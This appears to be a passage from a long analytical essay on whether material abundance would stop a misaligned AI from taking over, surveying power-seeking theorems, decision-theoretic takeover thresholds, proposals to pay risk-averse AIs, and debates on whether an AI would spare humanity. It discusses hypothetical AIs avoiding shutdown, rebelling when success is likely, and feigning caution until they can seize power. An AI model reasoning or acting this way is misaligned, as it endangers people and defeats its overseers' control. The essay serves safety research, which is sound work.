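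Several features of the model make taking resources easy. The agent can act everywhere at once, so a project on Earth doesn't keep it from pursuing another in the asteroid belt. It cares only about final states, so delay doesn't matter to it unless it loses resources by waiting. It also knows what each action will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could find the perfect plan, but they expect a powerful one to take the resources if it could work out how. They also expect an indifferent agent to trade with humans as long as it gains more by trade than by force. They think it is reasonable to assume that trade gains it more only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

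### Keeping options open

Other theorems concern an agent's options rather than its materials. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied *Markov decision processes*, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The agent's goal is a *reward function*, a list of how much each state is worth to it. They assumed the agent follows an *optimal policy*, always making the choice that brings the most reward over time.

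They define the power of a state as how well such an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the greatest total reward the agent can obtain starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent. R(s) is the reward for the starting state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control it. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

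Suppose a robot can either accept permanent shutdown or stay on and settle in the library or the garden. Each of these three final states has a random reward between 0 and 1. The average reward for shutdown is 1/2. A robot that stays on can pick the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3, so staying on gives it more power.

Staying on is also the right choice for most goals. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three final states (shutdown or settling in one of two rooms) in six ways. A patient robot prefers shutdown only in the two cases where shutdown is worth 3. With nine rooms instead of two, staying on would be best in nine cases out of ten.

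Turner and colleagues prove a general result. Roughly, if one choice leads to the same kinds of options as another plus some extra ones, then for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to outcomes favor the choice with more options as favor the other. Since shutdown usually leaves no further options in such models, they conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid it. Cheap energy wouldn't change such an agent's choice, because it stays on to be able to do more later, and abundance might even increase what it can do.

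This result falls well short of showing that humans would lose power. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking policies disempower other agents, and they describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

### Objections to the theorems

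The share of goals for which shutdown is best depends on how one describes the options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026; see also the earlier working paper on the same theme, *What power seeking theorems do not show*) replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might do something like count sheep. If accepting shutdown led the agent to three such states instead of one, shutdown would be best in three cases out of five. It seems more plausible that a sensible agent would see these states as much the same than that designers could make AIs safe by adding them. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what real agents will do.

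Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent's likely values by rearranging them. It is logically possible for someone who helps an old lady across the street to prefer robbing her, but it isn't just luck that they don't. Training likewise makes an AI far more likely to have some goals than others.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár addressed part of this worry in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their proof still relies on counting goals, but over a narrower range.

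Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. In a one-off decision between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favor either. In longer decisions, Gallow finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards having more choices later. None of these is a general bias towards survival or resources.

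One of Gallow's examples offers an AI a different prize each day. It can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. Most random desires would lead it to wait on the first day, because only one plan takes the first prize and many take a later one. But if the AI must choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that offers the same choice again if it survives, the same bias toward having more choices can lead it to pick roulette. Wanting more choices is therefore different from wanting to stay alive. It also differs from wanting humans gone, since a world with humans in it may give an AI more decisions to make.

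A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that one-off decisions leave out the main reason for gathering resources, which is to spend them later. Gallow's idea of random desires is also very broad, because it lets an AI value every complete history of the world separately, including its own choices along the way. Such an AI might love a future in which it earns money and builds a telescope, yet hate the same future if it earned the money a day earlier. It would have little general use for money. But developers mostly train AIs to produce results, such as working software or a profitable company, and a larger budget usually helps with those.

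In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in both answers. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers every lottery another does and some extra ones. If the position extends the agent's range in every direction, almost any agent would choose it and would give something up or take some risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute can have roughly this effect.

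But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants the ability to bring about the few good ones, which may require a different kind of power.

The prediction is firmer for an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects this to tempt most agents unless seeking power has very large downsides or their prospects without it are already very good. Abundance could protect humans by improving those prospects. One agent's power also does not always reduce another's. Several friends ordering a pizza each have complete power over the order if each would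 accept any topping another suggested. They come into conflict when they want different toppings and refuse to give way.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats humans' ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to it whatever its goal, so the argument does not need a theory of which goals are likely. It concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of this incentive but not its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction". *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) studies successive versions of the language model OLMo-3 saved during training. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check.) Another model scores the answers to six kinds of test for signs of instrumental reasoning. These scores measure what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do with real resources at stake.

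### Useful to have, or worth seeking

Showing that power would help an AI does not show that the AI would seek it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue many ends, but Gallow does not try to become one because the time and the risk of failure outweigh the benefits of the wealth. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. Thorstad adds that the AI would have to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, since an AI can gain resources without threatening anyone, for example by renting an extra server.

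The abundance argument grants that the AI cares nothing for humans, so its defenders cannot rely on scruples like Thorstad's. Drawbacks and risks still matter to an agent without scruples. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), sets out a way to weigh them, which a later essay developed further. The framework applies to an AI that makes and carries out plans, cares about results in the world, and looks far enough ahead to use any power it gains. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful.

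Carlsmith then breaks the incentive to take control into its parts. In symbols, the AI goes ahead if

p × G + (1 − p) × F − C > B.

Here p is the chance of success, G is the value of the power it would gain, F is the value of its situation if it fails, C is how much it dislikes the steps involved, and B is the value of its best alternative. In Carlsmith's example, an employee could steal $10 million from her company by hacking its payment system, with a 50 percent chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she would enjoy the money while on the run, how bad prison would be, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she likes her job.

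Suppose an AI with no scruples values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it values peace at 60, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If abundance raises the value of peace to 99, it needs a chance above 99 percent. But cheap energy can also make a successful takeover more valuable. If peace is worth 99 and a successful takeover is now worth 165, the threshold falls back to 60 percent. Abundance makes a takeover less attractive when it raises the value of peace by a larger proportion than the value of a successful takeover.

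The researcher Matthew Barnett emphasized the drawbacks of takeover in a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He argued that if living among powerful agents with different values were enough to make violent takeover worthwhile, history would contain far more attempts. Most people do not fully share one another's values, but they mostly trade and live under common laws. The comparison is less reassuring for a superintelligence, because no human has ever been able to overpower everyone else at little risk.

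Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover rely heavily on this kind of advantage. If an AI can win easily and in many different ways, it hardly needs to consider failure, and it can probably find a method that any scruples it has don't rule out. If it values leaving humans in power at 99 and a successful takeover at 100, a 99.9 percent chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile, but a 90 percent chance does not.

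## Whether an AI could have enough

An AI's incentive to keep peace with humans depends partly on how quickly extra resources lose their value to it. The second premise of the abundance argument, that plenty will meet an AI's wants, holds for some goals but not others. A goal is *satiable* if a limited amount of resources can fulfil it completely or almost completely. Calculating the first trillion digits of π is satiable, but an AI that wants to calculate as many digits as possible will never finish, however cheap computers become.

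### Three ways to value resources

Let w stand for an AI's resources, in dollars at today's prices, and u(w) for their value to the AI. An AI with a fixed budget then has a higher w once its supplies get cheaper. Three simple formulas cover the main possibilities:

- linear: u(w) = w
- logarithmic: u(w) = ln(w)
- bounded: u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

A linear AI values every extra dollar as much as the one before. A logarithmic AI values every doubling equally, so going from $1 to $2 is worth as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. Its resources have *diminishing marginal utility* (each further unit is worth less than the last), but their total value has no upper limit. For an AI with bounded wants, the total value approaches 1 but never passes it, and α sets how fast it approaches. If α is 0.01, the AI has 63 percent of the maximum value with $100 and 99.995 percent with $1,000.

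Suppose an AI ends up with $100 if it stays at peace, $1 trillion if it attempts a takeover and succeeds, and $1 if it attempts one and fails. Now suppose resources become a thousand times more plentiful, so that the AI gets $100,000 from peace and $1 quadrillion from a successful takeover, but still only $1 from a failed one. The table shows the lowest chance of success at which each AI would attempt a takeover.

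| The AI's wants | Before | After a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| Logarithmic | 17% | 33% |
| Bounded (α = 0.01) | 63% | practically 100% |

Abundance does not restrain an AI whose utility is linear in resources, because peace and takeover gain value in the same proportion. It somewhat restrains an AI with logarithmic utility, which has more to lose if a takeover fails. An AI with bounded utility becomes very hard to tempt, because peace already gives it nearly everything it could want.

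These results assume that the AI shares in the abundance while it is at peace. If peace still brought $100 and only the prize grew, the logarithmic AI's threshold would fall from 17 to 13 percent, making it more dangerous. The bounded AI's threshold would stay at 63 percent.

### The price of cooperation

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, a report published by Forethought in June, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose that developers train AIs to have bounded wants and then pay them. An unpaid misaligned AI has little to lose by rebelling, and a wage would give it more to lose. They recommend the bounded formula above, which economists call *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA). They point out that if an AI's wants were unbounded, a large enough prize would make it rebel, whatever humans offered and however poor its chances.

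In their main example, α is 0.01 and the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success. Success would bring it vast wealth, worth practically 1, and failure would leave it with nothing, worth 0. Rebellion is therefore worth 0.5. Humans offer the AI x dollars to cooperate, but it thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that they will pay. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

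This is true when x is greater than 100 × ln(51), or about 393.2, so an offer of $394 is enough. A linear AI with the same doubts would demand 98 percent of what it could win by taking over.

The $394 is the present value of all future payments, which comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10 percent a year. Copies of an AI may not care about one another's pay, so Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying each of them. A billion copies would cost about $100 million a day, which is very little compared with what a billion capable workers could produce. They also suggest paying far more than the minimum, in case developers have misjudged what the AI wants or how much it trusts them.

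Developers would not have to get α exactly right. An AI with an α of 0.000001 would cooperate for $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for superintelligent work. But if α is too high, the AI would be so risk-averse that it would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of getting away with it than accept a 51 percent chance of receiving $394.

Now raise the chance of a successful rebellion to 60 percent. Rebellion is worth 0.6, whereas cooperation can never be worth more than 0.51, even if humans offer the AI the whole universe. No sum is enough. In general, if p is the chance of a successful rebellion and q the chance of being paid, the necessary payment is

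x > (1/α) × ln(q / (q − p)),

and it exists only if q is greater than p. Humans could win the AI back by becoming more trustworthy. If it thought the chance of payment was 61 percent, about $412 would be enough, and at 99 percent the price would fall to about $94.

Abundance lowers the price of the AI's cooperation but doesn't change this condition. If everything the AI wants became ten times cheaper, humans could buy its cooperation for about $39 instead of $394, but the AI with a 60 percent chance of victory would still rebel. An AI with bounded wants compares probabilities, so its decision depends on how sure it is of keeping what it has.

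The same comparison could work in humans' favor. If another group offered the AI the universe to switch sides, and the AI thought it had at most a 50 percent chance of getting it, the AI would stay for the 51 percent chance of $394. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payment would probably not restrain an AI almost certain of victory. They hope to use payment earlier, with AIs that are less sure of winning, and to have those AIs help make their successors safe.

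Even an AI with a finite goal can use resources without limit if it wants to be certain of reaching that goal. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had counted correctly. More computers might raise its confidence only from 99.99 to 99.999 percent, but if it wants nothing else and loses nothing by adding them, it has no reason to stop.

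### Fear of loss and unpredictable humans

Under the CARA formula, no amount of wealth can raise an AI's utility above 1, but losses can lower it without limit. An AI $2,000 in debt would have a utility of 1 − e^20, or about −485 million. An AI can therefore have nearly everything it wants and still take extreme measures to avoid a loss.

Thornley and MacAskill illustrate how strong this fear could be by imagining an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. A similar AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of some worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare.

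An AI this afraid of disaster can still prefer to cooperate, even when a takeover could prevent one. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that a successful takeover would avert. If the AI rebels, with a 50 percent chance of success, the risk falls to 10 percent. If it cooperates, the risk stays at 20 percent, but there is a 51 percent chance that it has been paid and can use the money to offset part of the damage. The chance of a catastrophe with no such offset is then 9.8 percent, slightly less than the 10 percent under rebellion. The AI cooperates because it cares most about avoiding this worst case.

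An appendix to the report considers whether humans are a source of risk. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and spends its wages making them. Its purchases slightly change where people go and whom they meet, and eventually which children are born. Those children grow up to found different companies and buy different products, so nobody can predict how many paperclips the world will end up with. A cautious AI would dislike this uncertainty, and a successful takeover would remove it.

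Thornley and MacAskill calculate how much more humans would have to pay. They assume that a successful takeover yields 1,000 paperclips and that human unpredictability adds the same kind of random variation to every other outcome. Let M measure how bad this variation is for the AI, with M = 1 if there is none. The AI chooses the option with the smaller expected shortfall from its maximum utility:

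- cooperating: M × (0.49 + 0.51 × e^(−0.01x))
- rebelling: 0.5 × M + 0.5 × e^(−10)

With no variation, the AI needs enough money for 392.95 paperclips, and however large M becomes, it never needs more than enough for 393.18. The extra cost is small because unpredictable humans also affect the AI if its rebellion fails, and payment can bring the amount in brackets below 0.5.

This result again depends on payment being more likely than victory. If the chance of victory is 60 percent, M is multiplied by 0.4 when the AI rebels and by at least 0.49 when it cooperates, whatever the payment, so the more unpredictable humans are, the stronger its reason to rebel. The calculation also treats humans as random noise. People who deliberately tried to delete the AI would give it a separate motive.

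### Satisfying the cheap wants

A real AI may have many wants, some modest and others not. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Alex Mallen proposes that developers satisfy the modest ones, even those they never intended the AI to have. (Redwood Research studies how to use AIs safely even when they might be misaligned.) For example, if an AI wants a high score from the program that grades its work, developers can easily give it one. Mallen compares such wants to hunger, which isn't a virtue, but good people get hungry too, and almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat.

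Mallen says developers should satisfy an AI's wants that require little sacrifice only while they do not catch it undermining their control, and only after checking that doing so would not make it much less useful or leave it with more dangerous ambitions. Some wants always require a large sacrifice, such as a desire to cause harm, to shape the AI models that companies deploy, or to influence the distant future. The same is true of a desire for a high score if the AI wants the score as a step towards lasting power.

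Developers would find out how much is enough by offering the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was roughly indifferent, then give it that reward for every task on which it appeared to cooperate. In theory, an AI that wanted only cheap things would then rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep giving the reward. If it were 90 percent confident of that, its chance of success would have to exceed 89 percent.

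The plan can fail if the AI also has expensive wants, is very confident of winning, or doesn't believe that developers will keep their promise. The $394 example illustrates the dangers of confidence and distrust. If the AI has expensive wants, satisfying the ones that are cheap to satisfy can leave it freer to pursue the rest. Suppose cheap wants account for 90 percent of an AI's motivation and ambitious, misaligned ones for the other 10 percent. Once developers satisfy the cheap wants, ambition drives almost everything the AI does, though it would still be afraid of getting caught and losing its reward. Mallen notes that rulers face a similar difficulty, since well-fed subjects who hate the regime have more time and energy to organize a rebellion.

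General abundance would give developers less leverage over an AI than Mallen's scheme would. Under that scheme, they can withhold a reward if the AI misbehaves, but this wouldn't work on an AI that can meet all its easily satisfied wants itself. Abundance could therefore satisfy those wants while weakening the AI's reason to cooperate.

Mallen also worries that a satisfied AI might get lazy. Developers could train it to work hard again, but it might then undergo "hedonic adaptation" and no longer be satisfied by any reward that is easy to provide. Finding out what an AI wants is also hard, because it may expect developers to disapprove of an honest answer. When Mallen tried a version of the choice on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having such wants.

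Mallen thinks the plan is most promising for early AIs that mostly want to help and cannot yet take over, but do sloppy safety research because they care too much about their scores. Mallen doubts that a vastly more powerful AI would stay under human control unless its goals were mostly aligned.

### Editing wants down to a bliss point

Smith argues that an AI could make itself easy to satisfy. In the passage reproduced by Marginal Revolution, he refers to the economists' assumption of *local nonsatiation*, that however much someone has, some small change would leave them better off. He argues that an AI able to rewrite its own wants could instead reach a "bliss point" where no change would improve its situation, so it would have no use for infinite water, energy or land. He suggests giving fairly smart AIs this ability, so that one could turn itself into a "harmless stoner".

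Being able to edit its wants does not give an AI a reason to do so, because it would decide based on the wants it already has. A paperclip maximizer would refuse to make itself content with ten paperclips for the same reason it would resist retraining, which is that either change would lead to fewer paperclips.

Smith's idea works better for an AI that wants a particular internal state, such as a high reward signal. If it can maximize the signal itself, it has little immediate reason to acquire anything else. But if it also cares about its future reward, it has reason to protect the machine that holds the signal for as long as possible. Like Thornley and MacAskill's AI, it then has enough to satisfy it and an interest in keeping what it has.

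In the essay published by MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that companies would not settle for an AI that wanted little. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped there, Meta or one of a dozen startups would continue. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training an AI on harder problems tends to make it more persistent. Some humans stop working after earning $1 million, but others do not. A few contented AIs would not prevent someone from building an ambitious one later.

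This is a strong objection to Smith's stoner, who does no useful work, but a weaker one to an AI that works hard and wants little for itself, because companies would have no commercial reason to replace it. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of hedge funds, which design bonuses so that traders who are cautious with their own money take larger risks with the fund's. They also argue that diminishing marginal utility describes how an AI chooses between gambles, not how hard it will work for the next dollar. Mallen's worry about laziness is a reason for developers to test this claim before they rely on it.

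### Whether modest wants would last

Yudkowsky also doubts that a powerful AI's modest wants would stay modest. One of his arguments concerns *satisficing*, or accepting any result that is good enough. Suppose an AI will accept any plan with at least a 90 percent chance of making ten paperclips. Building a second AI that makes as many paperclips as possible would meet that standard, so the first AI's goal doesn't rule it out. Yudkowsky compares the first AI to a very lazy person whose laziest choice might be to build "non-lazy genies" to serve them.

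An AI with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) always prefers more resources to less and looks for the best plan available, unlike a satisficer, but extra resources soon add almost nothing to its utility. It would also have a reason not to build a successor whose utility is linear in resources, because the successor would take gambles that the AI considers terrible.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would have little reason to abandon its caution. Its preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so no series of trades that it would willingly accept could leave it worse off for certain. Expecting to face the same choice many times wouldn't change its mind either. Suppose it can have $40 for sure or flip a coin for $100. The flip is worth about $38 to it, so it takes the $40. A thousand independent flips are worth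 about $38,000 to it, so it still prefers a sure $40,000. An AI with logarithmic utility and little money might refuse one flip but accept a thousand, since the total would almost certainly be close to $50,000. A CARA AI's attitude to a given gamble also stays the same as it gets richer, so abundance would not make it take more risks.

These arguments answer the point about satisficing by showing that an ideal AI with CARA wants could consistently keep those wants. They do not show that training will produce such an AI. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instill CARA wants with an α of 0.01 in two Gemma and two Qwen language models, ranging from 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote descriptions of a cautious character, beginning with statements such as "I am risk-averse", and trained each model to answer as though it always had the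 description in front of it. They tested the models on gambles in formats not used in training.

The Gemma models learned to choose almost as the description required, while the Qwen models improved much less on the main test. In other formats, such as when the decision was buried in a longer piece of work, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the original format. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of caution. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which was unintended.

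The gambles in these tests were hypothetical, and a model that chooses cautiously in them might not be cautious if it had a real chance to take over. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that caution learned on small stakes may not carry over to such a choice. An AI with secret ambitions could also pretend to be cautious until it had that chance. Yudkowsky similarly notes that nobody has ever offered the universe to the people who seem to lack ambition.

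Another of Yudkowsky's arguments is harder to answer. If training gives an AI a hundred different wants, he expects at least one of them to be open-ended, so that a little more energy would always help. Suppose an AI has the bounded wants from before and one extra want that is very weak but has no limit:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) + w / 10¹².

A faint open-ended want matters more as the prize grows. In a gamble for $100,000, the extra want adds at most a ten-millionth to the AI's utility, so no ordinary test would reveal it. But suppose the AI has $1,000 if it stays peaceful and nothing if it rebels and fails. It would rebel for a prize of $1 trillion if its chance of success were above 50 percent, and for $1 quadrillion, a chance of 0.1 percent would be enough. Without the extra want, it would need a chance of more than 99.99 percent in both cases.

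Such an AI could never have enough, but it might still gain little by attacking humans if it could peacefully collect nearly all the same wealth from places where nobody lives.

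## What it would cost an AI to leave humanity alone

An AI that could get nearly all its wealth from empty space would still have to decide what to do about the Earth. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares pointed out, it can use the larger supplies elsewhere and the Earth as well. A company with 99 profitable mines will open a hundredth if that one makes money too, however much the others bring in. Economists call this a choice *at the margin*, meaning that the decision depends on what one more step adds and what it costs. In symbols, the AI leaves humans alone if

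K + C > G,

where G is what it gains by taking the things humans use, C is the cost of taking them, including any fight, and K is how much it values leaving humans as they are. Growing wealth shrinks G for an AI with bounded wants, but not for one whose utility is linear in resources.

Yudkowsky estimates G. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with a *Dyson sphere*, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures all its light. Leaving a hole for the Earth would reduce the energy it collects by the same fraction that $77 is of $170 billion, Yudkowsky's figure for the fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault. However rich Arnault is, he would send someone $77 only if he wanted to. And if an AI did want to keep people alive, it would not need a whole solar system's resources, since human bodies run on about 100 watts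 each. That comes to 800 billion watts for everyone, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. This barely weakens Yudkowsky's point, because Arnault chose causes he cared about. Another reader offered a closer comparison, in which you found a company earning $77 a year, Arnault seizes it and builds it into a business worth billions, and you ask to keep the $77 as a pension. Arnault might well agree, but only if he felt he owed you something or minded seeing you starve. For an AI without such feelings, K is zero, and the pension is a small loss with no benefit.

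### Checking the sunlight figure

Yudkowsky's fraction counts only the sunlight that hits the Earth, which is the least an AI could give up. A real gap might let much more escape. *Eternity in Six Hours* (Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, 2013) places its swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Because the Earth moves, a swarm there would need either a gap that moves with the Earth or a permanent empty ring in the plane of the Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a point of light, the ring would cover about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere around the Sun at that distance, nearly 100,000 times as much as a gap for the Earth's position at one moment. Collectors that could steer aside as the Earth passed would avoid almost all of this loss, but they would need engines.

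However, the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and we get light from its whole disc. To leave the disc unobstructed, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometers across.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of Arnault's fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that hits the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A moving gap that leaves the whole Sun visible | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
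| A fixed ring, treating the Sun as a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7.2 million |
| A fixed ring that leaves the whole Sun visible | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | $1.3 billion |

Most of the light passing through the larger gaps would miss the Earth, so extra collectors beyond the Earth's orbit could catch it and reduce the loss back towards half a billionth of the Sun's output. Alternatively, the AI could leave no gap and light the Earth with lamps. If the lamps turned a third of their power into suitable light, they would use about 1.4 billionths of the Sun's output.

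Heat is a bigger difficulty. A swarm that uses all the Sun's energy has to radiate it away as infrared. If the swarm radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive as much power in infrared as it now gets in sunlight. With sunlight also arriving through a gap in the swarm, the planet would absorb more than twice as much heat as it does today, enough to warm it by roughly 60°C.

In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, the solar-energy researcher Peters (2025) concluded that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar panels around the Sun only if the sphere lay outside the Earth's orbit, and that the planet would warm even then. Peters's example is a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would cover 22 percent of the full sphere, according to pv magazine. It would turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3°C.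 The supply of silicon also limits the design, so the other 96 percent can't all be attributed to sparing the Earth.

An AI could instead build the swarm closer to the Sun and shield the Earth with a ring-shaped mirror that reflects the swarm's heat but lets direct sunlight through the middle. The mirror would need about a hundred times the area of the Earth's disc. That is 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the area of a complete swarm at Mercury's distance, which would be like asking Arnault for about $50,000. Keeping the Earth habitable might therefore take a share several hundred times larger than Yudkowsky's figure, but still less than a millionth of the total.

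### How much an AI would have to care

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI, Benson-Tilsen's co-author, applies the same argument to living things. He says from memory that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on that area.

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On et al., 2018) estimates that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning them would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, enough to supply humanity's present energy use for more than 30 years. The Sun gives off that much every 50 microseconds. The biosphere is therefore a valuable fuel for an AI confined to the Earth but almost worthless to one with a Dyson sphere. Nate Soares argues that an AI could still have a reason to burn it, because the extra energy could help the AI send out probes sooner and so reach galaxies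 that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

In a reply to the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that Soares had not said how much the AI would gain from killing humans. Christiano guessed that it would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, mostly by avoiding delay. He thought keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI's expansion by about a month, or by only hours or days if AI develops as fast as MIRI expects. Burning the biosphere would add almost nothing to the gain. Killing people might help a weak AI win a conflict, but a fairly advanced civilization could use less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans ever seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion.

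Christiano argued that with so little to gain, an AI's decision would depend on whether it has even a slight preference about human survival. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that to preserve the environment, to avoid killing strangers they barely care about, or to respect gods they doubt exist. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, so he would not be surprised if it had some small concern for the civilization that created it. It might also spare humans because someone else, such as aliens it met later, would reward it for doing so.

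A slight preference can also go against humans. Christiano's examples are an AI that wants to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data center, one that is in a hurry, and one that dislikes people. He estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions, and thought war between AIs was the most likely cause. Weak AIs might also kill many people while taking over. He thought all of these were more likely than an AI killing humans for their resources because it did not care about people at all.

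Soares answered that the post was about an utterly indifferent AI, and that he had not thought much about the rest. He expected one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, so he didn't expect long fights over resources. He found it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he thought it would build an improved imitation, which he counts as killing the originals. He suggested that people who set out to preserve nature might similarly redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. He also holds that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it gets more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise calls it unlikely that AI would care about humans even slightly.

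The researcher Carl Shulman, who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's reply, added that an AI would not need to kill people to stop them causing trouble. Providing several superintelligent police for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive, and the police could also run the place where the humans lived. Suppose each person had ten robot guards that used 1,000 watts apiece. The guards would draw about 8 × 10¹³ watts, or 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output, so Shulman is clearly right about an AI with a Dyson sphere. But that is four times as much energy as humanity uses today. An AI that still depended on the Earth's power stations would need much less energy to kill or disarm people than to guard them.

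Neither side of this exchange thinks plentiful resources alone would save humans. In Christiano's account, people survive because the AI cares about them a little, which is enough when resources are abundant.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks sparing humans would delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and that a delay of less than a year is very likely. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He gives about an 85 percent chance that a misaligned AI in full control would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and about a 70 percent chance that it would have a motive strong enough to make it do so. A reader who accepted the reasoning put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15 percent. These numbers are guesses, and the disagreement is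 almost entirely about K, which abundance doesn't settle.

Caring "a little" can also mean two things. An AI might set aside a billionth of whatever it has, as Christiano's comparison with human spending suggests, or it might value humanity at some fixed amount, such as one star. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and a billionth of that is 20 galaxies. An AI of the second kind would refuse to give up that much. The more it could reach, the more it would see itself as losing by sparing humans, so abundance makes things worse. One LessWrong reader made a similar point on a smaller scale, that an AI willing to pay $1 for your survival won't save you if it is dismantling the planet and has to build you a new home in orbit.

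### While humans and AIs share the Earth

By leaving humanity alone, an AI would give up a billionth of everything it might ever own. The share is much larger during the *transition period*, while AIs and humans depend on the same land, power stations and factories, because humans hold a large part of what is available. Farms and pasture cover about a third of the land. People use nearly all the electricity, and they also need a climate they can live in.

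Nobody knows how long this period would last. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* quotes a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that a large population of superhuman AIs might have spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light within a year or two, and argues for a closer look at what building a Dyson sphere requires. Armstrong and Sandberg's design takes 31 years to turn Mercury into solar collectors, with most of the work done in the last four. They assumed that each batch of material would take five years to mine, process and launch. An AI starting with the factories of 2026 would first have to build an industry that could reach Mercury.

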